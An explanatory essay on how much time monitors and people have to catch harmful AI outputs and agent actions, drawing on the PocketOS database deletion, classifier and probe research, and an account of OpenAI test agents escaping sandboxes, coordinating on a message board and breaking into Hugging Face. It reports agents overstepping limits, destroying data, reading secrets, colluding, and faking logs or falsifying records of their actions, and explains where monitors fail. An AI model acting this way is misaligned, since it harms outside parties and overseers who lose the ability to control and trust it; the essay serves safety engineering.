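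When Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, it replied with what he calls a confession, saying it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and listing the rules it had broken. A model writes such a reply after the event, from the same conversation the user can read, so it is poor evidence of what led to the deletion. The reply does point to a rule Crane could check in the agent's instructions, which barred destructive commands unless the user requested them. Cursor also advertises guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy a live system. Neither the rule nor the guardrails prevented the request. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing".

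The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane, quoting Railway's documentation, says Railway stored them in the volume they were meant to protect, so they were deleted with it. Abdelwahab writes that the request set off a cascade of deletions that made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab also says the customer has all its data back, but doesn't say which copy it came from. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives two days for the recovery and 30 hours for the outage,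 but in Crane's post 30 hours is how long he had waited without an answer about recovery.

Some deletions take longer. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or about 480 files a second. At that speed, an automatic cutoff has time to limit the loss, but a person has very little. If the rate was steady, a user who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost 4,800 files, while software that paused any command after its hundredth deletion would have limited the loss to 100.

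### Can the model's own computations give notice?

A model writes token by token, so software can read the start of a harmful answer before the model finishes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier, a model trained to label text as harmful or harmless, first judges the user's message. As the model answers, the classifier reads each new batch of tokens together with the conversation so far, because an answer can look harmless without its question.

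Running a good classifier on everything takes a lot of compute, so a lighter one screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the better one. In one version, about 10 per cent of exchanges went on to the second stage. In the final version, the first classifier is a linear probe. At each token, it computes a harm score as a learned weighted sum of the model's activations, the internal numbers the model has already computed.

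The probe triggers at about the time harmful content appears. Anthropic's researchers average its score over 16 tokens so that one odd token cannot trigger it. They also weight the training so that the probe can confidently rate the start of an answer as harmless when only the later part is harmful. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, the averaging delays detection by about a third of a second. This is early enough for a weapon recipe, because the danger lies in a long, detailed answer, most of which is still unwritten. It can be too late for a leaked password, because a dozen characters can appear on the user's screen before the average has had time to rise.

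The catch rate in real use is unknown, because measuring it would require counting the attacks that got through unnoticed. Anthropic instead paid people to try to get its systems to answer eight test questions. It counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The previous design, which judged questions and answers separately, had 13 such failures in 695,000 attempts. A single classifier that read both together had 2 in 226,000, and the two-stage version without probes had 5 in 569,000. The last two rates are about half the first, though they rest on very few failures. The final system, with probes, did best. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no single method got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's.

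False alarms also fell, with the final system flagging 0.05 per cent of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, against 0.38 per cent for the version Anthropic described in 2025. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found methods that worked universally against the two-stage version without probes.

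An alarm can come even earlier if it depends only on the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it reads the user's message. Such a probe can fire before the model writes the first token of its answer. The main weakness was long input, because a simple probe averages its score over every token, and a few harmful lines in a long document hardly change the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful tokens score +5, harmless tokens score −1, and the probe fires when the average is above zero. With 20 harmful tokens, a 40-token message averages +2 and the probe fires, but a 10,000-token document averages −0.99 and it doesn't. The paper's preferred probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten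 tokens and uses the highest, so the document's length matters much less.

Kramár and colleagues set two limits on a probe's score. The system treats requests below the lower limit as harmless and those above the upper limit as harmful, and it sends the rest to a full language model. The combination sent about 8 per cent of cases to the language model and made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide. The probe by itself costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Their main measure combines missed attacks with false alarms and gives false alarms the most weight, so it can't be converted into the share of attacks caught. Google has put probes of this kind into Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to them.

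Neither company's classifiers would be much use against the PocketOS deletion, because the command looked like ones engineers send every day. It was harmful because of the volume it named.

Pandya and colleagues therefore train their guardrail, a safety filter, on the consequences of actions. For each action an agent proposes, the guardrail estimates how close the system will come to failure if the fallback policy then acts as well as it can. They trained a small language model both to make this estimate and to carry out the recovery, by having it practise in simulators that scored the outcome.

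One of their shopping tests shows why this is harder than watching a total. The cart holds seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. An unguarded Llama model removed these, in order:

| Item removed | Cart total | Lowest total still reachable |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | $469.89 | $31.46 |
| $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
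| $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

The final column, calculated from the prices, gives the lowest total the agent could still end up with. Although the cart total fell at every step, this minimum stayed at $31.46 until the third removal raised it to 99 cents over the limit, which made failure certain. Because the minimum did not approach the limit gradually, a monitor would have had to test the third removal before the agent made it.

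With the guardrail, the same cart finished at $40.94. The guardrail succeeded on seven of eight carts, the unguarded Llama model on five, and the much larger GPT-4o, also unguarded, on seven. In the driving test, which had more data, a car had to steer past obstacles. It failed in 18.8 per cent of runs with the guardrail, which had only a written description of the car's position, and in 13.2 per cent with a version that could read the exact position. The monitor caught about 56 per cent of the unsafe actions and wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of the safe ones. Pandya and colleagues attribute the misses to overconfidence in the fallback's ability to recover.

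They also trained a conventional classifier to predict only whether the next action would itself cause a crash. They paired it with a recovery policy that drove nearly as well as the best one when it had control throughout. The pair barely improved on the unguarded driver, because the classifier flagged danger only once the crash was unavoidable.

The method needs a simulator that predicts consequences correctly and a definition of failure fixed in advance. For PocketOS, the simulator would have needed data showing which volume held the live database. A company that records that in machine-readable form could block the deletion with a one-line rule.

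### Five hundred false alarms for each catch

When harm is rare, even a good detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that one agent action in 100,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. In 10 million actions, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 50,000 harmless ones, which is about 526 false alarms for every true catch.

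| Harmful actions | Harmless actions wrongly flagged | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 526 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 53 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 5.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 |

A better catch rate hardly helps. At 100 per cent, the first row would still have 500 false alarms per catch.

At the rates in the first row, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would get about 5,000 false alarms a day. Checking them at two minutes each would take 167 hours, or 21 people working full time, to find nine or ten real cases. Process operators stop responding at far lower alarm volumes, so a person can't be the first to review this monitor's alarms.

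Software can block flagged actions itself, but each false flag then becomes a refusal, which is why Anthropic worked so hard to keep the flag rate low. If one exchange in 100,000 were dangerous, even a classifier that caught every one would be wrong in 49 of every 50 flags at a flag rate of 0.05 per cent. A wrong refusal is tolerable in a chat, but it may do more damage when an agent is halfway through a job.

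The bottom row of the table suggests that a better remedy is to check only the kinds of action where harm is concentrated. Suppose that one action in 1,000 can permanently destroy or disclose something, and that all harmful actions are among these. Then one in 100 of these actions is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 of all actions. The same monitor, applied only to this group, would raise about 15 alarms a day at the company above, and nine or ten would be real. The company could even have people approve all 1,000 such actions a day, which would take about 33 hours of work. Sorting actions this way requires only a list of what each command can do, not a judgement about the agent's intentions.

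### Holding the action until it passes a check

An action can't proceed during a pre-execution check, so it doesn't matter whether a person takes ten minutes or a day to respond. The equivalent in a plant would be a valve that stays shut until somebody opens it.

Railway had a similar safeguard on its website, where a customer had to confirm the deletion of a project, and deletions of projects and volumes then waited 48 hours. The agent instead sent its request to an older address in Railway's API, which immediately carried out any request with a valid token. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. But an agent that can send the request can also type the name. Requiring approval by text message would prevent the agent from confirming the deletion by itself, as long as it has no access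 to the phone.

Mathematical proof can partly settle whether such a check has gaps. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove properties of the software that stands between a model and the outside world. Their proof lets the model return any action the software accepts, in any order, so it holds however capable or hostile the model is. Each action has a type, such as "delete a file" with a path attached, and a written policy states which effects are allowed.

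The proof first shows that a simplified model of the software obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions. It then shows that every step of the real software matches a step of the simplified model, so the real software obeys the policy too. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verifies both parts. Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, unrelated to PocketOS. They compare the result to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which fall under gravity when active control is lost.

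A monitor with a 95 per cent catch rate can't offer that guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have on the world passes through the checked interface, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The PocketOS agent could run commands on a computer that had an internet connection and a powerful token on its disk. When "run this command" is a permitted action, the interface receives the command as text, and the policy would have to determine from that text what the command will do. To meet the condition, PocketOS would have had to remove that action or cut off its network access, and also keep tokens off the machine. Railway's protections failed in the same way, because they covered the website but left another route open.

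The method cannot tell harmful text from harmless text, for a related reason. A rule can require that an email go only to addresses inside the company, because the address is a separate field with a definite value. Whether the body of the email is a lie, or a paraphrase of a trade secret, depends on its meaning. Every sentence, true or false, is a valid value of the type "text", so a policy can only allow all text, block all text, or pass it to a classifier, whose accuracy then limits the safeguard. Moon and Varshney state that truthfulness and non-deception are outside their scope. For chat answers, where text is the entire output, this leaves only classifiers, which make errors.

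For actions, the case for checks outside the model has grown stronger as incidents have accumulated. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, collected 52 failures of AI systems between March 2016 and January 2026 and asked which layer of the surrounding software could have prevented or limited each one. They argue that training the model is not enough and that safety should come from the surrounding software, through sandboxes and permission gates. The survey supports this less firmly than its size suggests, because a researcher who looks back at an accident for a barrier that could have stopped it will usually find one. It is harder to know in advance which barrier to build and how often it would block legitimate work.

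Removing the dangerous command avoids that drawback. Prisma, which makes database tools, did this in July 2026. Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the new version has no reset command for an agent to call. This is the software equivalent of the thick-walled vessel. The change covers only Prisma's own tools, and an agent that holds the database password can still send a deletion command by another route.

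### How long after the output does the harm come?

If nothing stops the output, there may still be time before it hurts anyone.

| Output or action | What must still happen before harm | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a weapon | Someone obtains materials, learns the techniques and builds it | Suppliers, police, the developer reporting the user |
| A password posted in public | Someone finds and uses it | Changing the password |
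| A medical record sent to a stranger | The stranger reads it | Almost nothing |
| A deleted database | Customers need the data | Restoring a copy |

Weapon instructions leave the longest interval between output and harm, because they take minutes to read but a weapon takes far longer to build. Cunningham and colleagues' scoring fits this, since it does not count one answer on its own as a high-risk failure. Once the user has copied the text, the remaining warning signs are purchases and experiments, seen only by people who do not know about the conversation. The developer can help by quickly reviewing flagged conversations and passing on the serious ones, but conversations the classifier misses get no such review.

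The harm from a leaked secret can be complete as soon as the secret is delivered. The owner of a leaked password can still prevent harm by changing it, if they learn of the leak before a thief uses it. A leaked medical record has no such remedy, because nobody can change the facts in it.

PocketOS had a short interval of this kind. The deletion came on Friday afternoon, and the customers who suffered most were the rental offices that opened on Saturday morning with people at the counter and no record of their bookings. Detection was quick, since Crane reached Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, but recovery took two days, longer than the single night before those offices opened.

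### Adding time

A plant engineer who finds that liquid could overflow a drum in three minutes can install a bigger drum. Liquid still flows in at the same rate, but the drum takes longer to overflow. Engineers call the extra space holding volume, and they add it to give operators time to respond. Software designers can provide that time at lower cost by putting a delay between a request and its effect.

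Within days, Railway changed the interface the agent had used so that it keeps deleted data for 48 hours and lets the customer undo the deletion. Replying to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a member of Railway's team explained that the website had offered this grace period for some time and that the company had extended it to the request the agent sent. Railway also delays the deletion of backups, so they are no longer deleted immediately along with the original data. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, so under the new rule he would have had nearly 48 hours left to undo it.

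Railway's handling of tokens is less settled. Crane wrote that every token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered narrower tokens, including some limited to one project and one environment, but admits that the screens for creating a token did not make the choice clear and that the easiest path gave the most access. The company has promised to look at this again. It also steers agents towards a newer connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab describes the approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

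The delay works only if it covers every way of deleting data and the agent cannot shorten it. An agent trying to free up space might empty the bin immediately if the same token allowed it. Somebody also has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. Ng and colleagues cite a case in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the loss. A user who trusts such logs may not reverse the deletion in time. This is one reason for the other half of their proposal, that software should refuse an agent's claim to have finished a task until it has evidence such as test results or a list of changed files. Only two of the 12 agent systems they examined documented such a requirement. Even a delayed deletion can take a service offline until someone reverses it, so customers may be harmed even if no data is lost.

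Separate backups limit the damage when it is too late to intervene. They have to be stored where the agent can't reach them with any password it might find, so a copy in the same volume isn't enough. The loss also depends on the backup's age. PocketOS's copy was three months old, so three months of bookings were missing. A nightly copy under a different account would have cut that to a day.

Limiting the size of a single call slows the damage. In the case of the 48,000 files, a rule that any command deleting more than 100 files must wait for approval would have held up the deletion until someone approved it. An agent could get around that rule by sending 480 commands of 100 files each, so the limit also has to apply to the total over an hour or a day, just as banks cap both single payments and daily totals.

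All of these measures have drawbacks. Railway has to store data its customers wanted deleted, and an engineer who needs to clear a volume has to wait or ask. For messages and payments the delay can be short, because holding an email to an outside address for ten minutes rarely matters and gives the sender a chance to recall it. An undo period can't help once the recipient has read the email, so a company that cannot accept a particular disclosure has to keep the information out of the agent's reach.

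## Do failures that take many steps leave time to respond?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Agents in the same research environment had been trying to get around its restrictions since May, so OpenAI had about nine weeks to notice and stop them, whereas PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. People at OpenAI saw warning signs at least three times before the break-in, but the tests were still running when it happened.

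### Nine weeks of warnings

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. In July the agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They worked in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have had no open access to the internet, and shared one internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies to customers to measure the most the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

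| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to get round the internet block and fails | No response reported |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on the package service | No response reported |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet | A team at OpenAI notices at about this time |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the package service | |
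| 27 June | | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashes the package service | A second alert; staff find the takeover and take the service offline |
| 7 July | | Security tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts them off on 13 July |
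| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert at 12:03 UTC; staff begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI links the events to Hugging Face and blocks the test |

OpenAI's list of events begins on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the package service, but one stray file is a weak warning.

The alert of 27 June came a day after the agents had gained administrator control. The staff on call correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving each other messages, but advised that the run didn't have to stop. They were working from a true reading, unlike the operators at Texas City, who trusted a false one. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. One possible reason is that a run that asks agents to attack software produces traffic that looks like an attack even when nothing is wrong. The alarm on the Texas City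 tower was also a poor sign of trouble, because crews habitually filled the tower past the alarm level.

The agents' first interruption came a week later, when they overloaded the package service and it crashed. Staff investigated the outage, found that an intruder had taken control of the service, and shut it down.

A team had seen both the messages and the internet access in late May, which might have led to an earlier stop. But the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published on the same day as the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI "knew in late May", which is true of some of its employees. The technical report says that early signals "could have triggered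 an earlier response", a sentence quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, while the summary says they "should have".

The research environment had alarms, but nothing in it halted a run automatically. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors, which search a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests.

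### The second climb

The rebuild wiped the message board, closed the route the agents had used to gain administrator control, and removed a login they had all shared. On 6 July the new service blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses, but about 47 hours after it came online, an agent was on the internet again.

| Stage | Before the rebuild | After the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Message left for other agents | 12 May | 8 July |
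| Unauthorised internet access | 26 May | 8 July |
| Break-in at an outside party | None in OpenAI's report | 9 July |
| Administrator control of the package service | 26 June | 13 July |

The first climb took 45 days from the first message to administrator control. In the second, agents broke into an outside party's system a little over 32 hours after getting back onto the internet. Their first target was an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, and they used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Someone judging by the first climb would have expected this to take weeks.

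OpenAI's report gives a reason for the difference. The research model had trained while the message board and internet access existed, and repairing the service did not change what the model had learned. The agents therefore restarted with the habits that had caused the trouble, whereas a vessel that has tripped restarts from normal pressure.

The order of the stages also changed. Before the rebuild, administrator control was the most serious stage the agents had reached, so it would have been a natural place for an alarm. After the rebuild, they reached it on 13 July, four days after the first break-in and two days after they began taking data from Hugging Face. An alarm limit gives warning only if the excursion crosses it before reaching harm, and an agent looking for any route to its goal has no reason to take the stages in the same order twice.

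### Thirteen hours over a weekend

The agents obtained their first data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Saturday, and ran their first command there at 16:07. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how the attack progressed so quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety group, sent three people to work at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. When one agent found a way in and another posted a working copy of the method, hundreds stopped what they were doing and followed. In the purchasing agent example, running copies in parallel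 multiplied the number of steps taken during a response, but here the copies also told each other which steps worked.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. A responder who needed an hour to act would have let about 160 actions through at that rate, and probably far more at the peak.

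Hugging Face found the intrusion when it used a language model to sort its security signals and noticed that several were related. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers spread through the company's clusters over a weekend, and that the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The attack was weakening before Hugging Face cut off access. METR found that many of the agents, including every main coordinator it had identified, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and it doesn't know why. OpenAI's alarms did not help end the attack.

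OpenAI's alerts also came at weekends, on Saturday 27 June and on Sundays 5 and 19 July. The 19 July alert went off at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Three dates may be a coincidence, but the software runs all week, so a response time that holds only on weekday afternoons is of little use.

On 19 July, OpenAI started the shutdown five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, at 14:43, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 they controlled the machine that the package service ran on, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account, which staff deleted eight hours later.

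### One hour, if everything works

OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

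The monitoring is required for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and for tests that involve tools, in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a newer and more capable model, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

Under the rule, the staff on call need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. The rule also brings back the problem of false alarms. If most severe alerts turn out to be false, responders will either pause a lot of legitimate research or get used to finding quick reasons to let runs continue.

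The two half-hours add up to one hour between the monitor flagging the activity and the decision to pause. The activity may have begun some time before the monitor flagged it, and stopping the agents after the decision takes more time.

Stopping the agent was the slow part of the response to an incident on Sunday 20 September, when an agent in a training run got onto the internet from a sandbox that should have prevented it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and somebody needed more than two hours to stop it by hand. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the total as two and a half hours. The harm was slight. The agent had sent at least 20 questions to a public chatbot,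 including one about the capital of France.

The person responded quickly but the shutdown was slow, as with the motor-driven valve at Foord's power station. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions, pauses training* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety case for the run, which had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption held. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since its August changes.

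OpenAI therefore has three response times to compare with the time available: the one in its rule and the two it has achieved.

| Time available | Left after 1 hour (the rule) | Left after 2.5 hours (20 September) | Left after 5.6 hours (19 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a day (the notice OpenAI claims its new monitoring would have given) | More than 23 hours | More than 21 hours | More than 18 hours |
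| Under 13 hours (one Hugging Face machine to administrator access) | Under 12 hours | Under 10.5 hours | Under 7.5 hours |
| 9 seconds (the PocketOS deletion) | None | None | None |

If OpenAI had received an alert when the agents ran their first command at Hugging Face, even the slowest of these responses would have fitted within the 13 hours. A response would have limited the damage but not prevented it, because the first machine the agents controlled already belonged to someone else. An hour is 400 times as long as the PocketOS deletion took, so no version of the rule would help there.

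### A day's notice, in hindsight

The first row of the table relies on OpenAI's claim that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim about its own product, after the event.

One reason to believe that failures that take many steps leave time to respond is that the agents wrote down what they were doing. On 9 July, one noted in its reasoning that it could run its own code at Modal. During the attack on Hugging Face, an agent described what they were doing as "arguably unauthorized". METR's investigators, working from about 1,300 transcripts, also found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway. A program that read this reasoning would have had plenty of evidence to find. But agents may not stay this open,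 and METR found that some had worked on falsifying the record of their own actions.

There are several reasons to doubt this claim. For its review of the incident, OpenAI used the investigation's findings to make its monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, the replay partly tested it on behaviour it had already been improved to detect. METR did not check the claim, because OpenAI's response and planned remedies were outside the scope of the investigation. A replay also can't show how people would have responded to the page. On 27 June they had an accurate alert and let the run continue.

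The length of the warning also depends on which breach it is measured to. OpenAI counts to the breach of Hugging Face, but the agents had broken into the application at Modal about 44 hours before they took the first data from Hugging Face. A page that arrived 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have matched OpenAI's description but come too late for Modal's customer.

OpenAI had tried a similar replay earlier in the summer, with a different model that could work on its own for long periods. It put the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. Because the company chose only situations that had already gone wrong, the replay couldn't measure how often the monitor would raise false alarms, which staff would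 need to know before agreeing to stop work for every alert.

### Counting messages or weighing them

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and measured how often agents communicated without permission. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents passing each other data they should not have shared, rose sharply. OpenAI charted the two rates on different scales, so serious cases may still have been a small part of the total at the end of the run. The difference between the two trends is relevant to deciding which quantity a monitor should track.

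Suppose, for illustration, that agents send 5,000 unauthorised messages a week, of which 5 are serious. Over some weeks the serious ones increase to 100 while the rest stay the same. The weekly total rises to 5,095, an increase of 1.9 per cent. This would be easy to miss, because a count of that size typically varies by about 70 either way by chance. A separate count of serious messages would show a twentyfold increase.

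An engineer could set the alarm for serious messages close to their normal number. If that number is 5 a week, chance alone would produce 12 or more in only about one week in 180, so an alarm at 12 would give a false warning about once every three and a half years. It would also sound long before the number reached 100. Counting all messages would leave nothing out, but the harmless ones would make a rise in serious messages harder to see.

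One difficulty with monitoring severity is that somebody has to decide in advance what counts as serious. In May, a note asking whether any other agent had a missing file would hardly have qualified, yet the message board began with it. A second indicator, the number of agents in contact with each other, could have covered that gap. On the evening of 8 July one agent started the main board, and within a few hours more than 50 were using it. The count would have shown this growth whatever the messages contained. OpenAI meant these agents to work in isolation, so the normal count was zero and any higher number could have triggered an alarm.

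### How far ahead can software see a violation?

The agents in OpenAI's sandboxes had to break one restriction after another before they could harm anyone outside. Each of those steps was a precursor that somebody could have watched for. An agent without a sandbox has fewer restrictions to break, so there are fewer precursors to watch for.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on a single cyber security challenge that it had run 122 times with several models, deliberately allowing internet access. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, which the institute names as a possible contributing cause.

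About one run in twelve was bad, with an average of two unsanctioned actions in each bad run. An alarm on unauthorised internet access would have been useless, because the agents were authorised to use the internet and could go straight from permitted browsing to an unsanctioned act. Earlier runs did give some warning about later ones. If every run had the same one-in-twelve chance of an incident, a tester would have had a 58 per cent chance of seeing at least one in the first ten runs, and could then have halted the other 112. But that warning would have come from harm that had already happened, and the estimate is rough because the chance clearly differed between models.

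Another approach, used in *Pro2Guard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), is to predict a violation from the pattern of an agent's steps. The system groups the situations an agent can be in into a limited number of states and estimates from records of past runs how often the agent moves from one state to another. During a run, it calculates the probability that the agent will eventually reach an unsafe state and intervenes when that probability passes a limit the user has set.

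Take an invented agent with two working states, normal and probing, where probing means testing its restrictions. From normal, each step has a 90 per cent chance of staying normal, a 9 per cent chance of finishing the job safely and a 1 per cent chance of moving to probing. From probing, each step has a 50 per cent chance of going back to normal, a 30 per cent chance of more probing and a 20 per cent chance of harm. The probabilities of eventual harm, written *p*, then satisfy

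*p*(normal) = 0.9 × *p*(normal) + 0.01 × *p*(probing)

*p*(probing) = 0.5 × *p*(normal) + 0.3 × *p*(probing) + 0.2

and the solution is about 3 per cent from normal and 31 per cent from probing. With a limit of 10 per cent, the system raises an alarm as soon as the agent starts to probe.

The alarm is good because it marks a tenfold rise in risk, but it may leave very little time to respond. Among the probing agents that end in harm, 65 per cent cause it at the next step. The system can still prevent harm by automatically holding the next action, but a person who receives the same alarm will usually be too late. A developer therefore has to measure both how likely harm is after an alarm and how much time the alarm leaves.

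The published results show the same gap. In simulated household tasks, *Pro2Guard* at its most cautious settings intervened early in up to 93.6 per cent of unsafe cases. In simulated driving, it predicted every collision and traffic violation, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. An automatic brake needs much less time than that, but OpenAI's rule allows nearly 47 times as long just for the alert to go out. The researchers could also list the possible dangers in both settings beforehand, whereas the July agents were finding flaws nobody knew about.

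In the Hugging Face incident, a cruder predictor was available before any agent took a step, namely whether any OpenAI model had ever solved the task. There were 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part in the message board the longer it let them reason. Both findings come from one test, and OpenAI worked them out afterwards. Still, a developer could use them without any monitor, by removing tasks that seem impossible or by limiting how long an agent may work on one before a person looks at it.

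### Harm that builds over a conversation

A chatbot takes no action between messages and can't break out of anything, but a conversation can last for months, and some harms develop that slowly.

Part of the change can happen in the model as a conversation goes on. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li and colleagues gave chatbots instructions about how to behave and let them talk to each other. Models of that time, including GPT-3.5, drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows.

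Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built something close to a gauge for this in *The Assistant Axis*. They recorded the internal activations of three open models as the models played many different characters, and found one main direction that separates the usual helpful assistant from the other characters. Software can measure a model's position along that direction at every reply. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding, but moved away when an emotionally vulnerable user confided in them or when the user pressed them about their own nature. Harmful replies were more likely the further the models had moved. Keeping the activations within their normal range cut harmful replies to attempted jailbreaks by about half, with little loss of ability.

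This gauge may give no early warning, because the model's position can move far in a single reply. It depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on where the model had been before. A developer can still use the gauge to trigger an intervention when it crosses a threshold, as the researchers did. The user's condition may change more slowly than the model's position, which would make it a better basis for an alarm.

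According to one lawsuit, such an alarm existed. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California court that August. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm content. They also allege that the weekly number rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

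OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. In its November 2025 court reply, it argued that the complaint quotes selectively from the conversations and that the full record shows ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken its terms of use.

If the counts in the complaint are right, the warning lasted for months, so a reviewer who took even a week would have been in time. The software was already producing the signal. The complaint describes an alarm limit with no response attached to it, which was also OpenAI's position on 27 June 2026.

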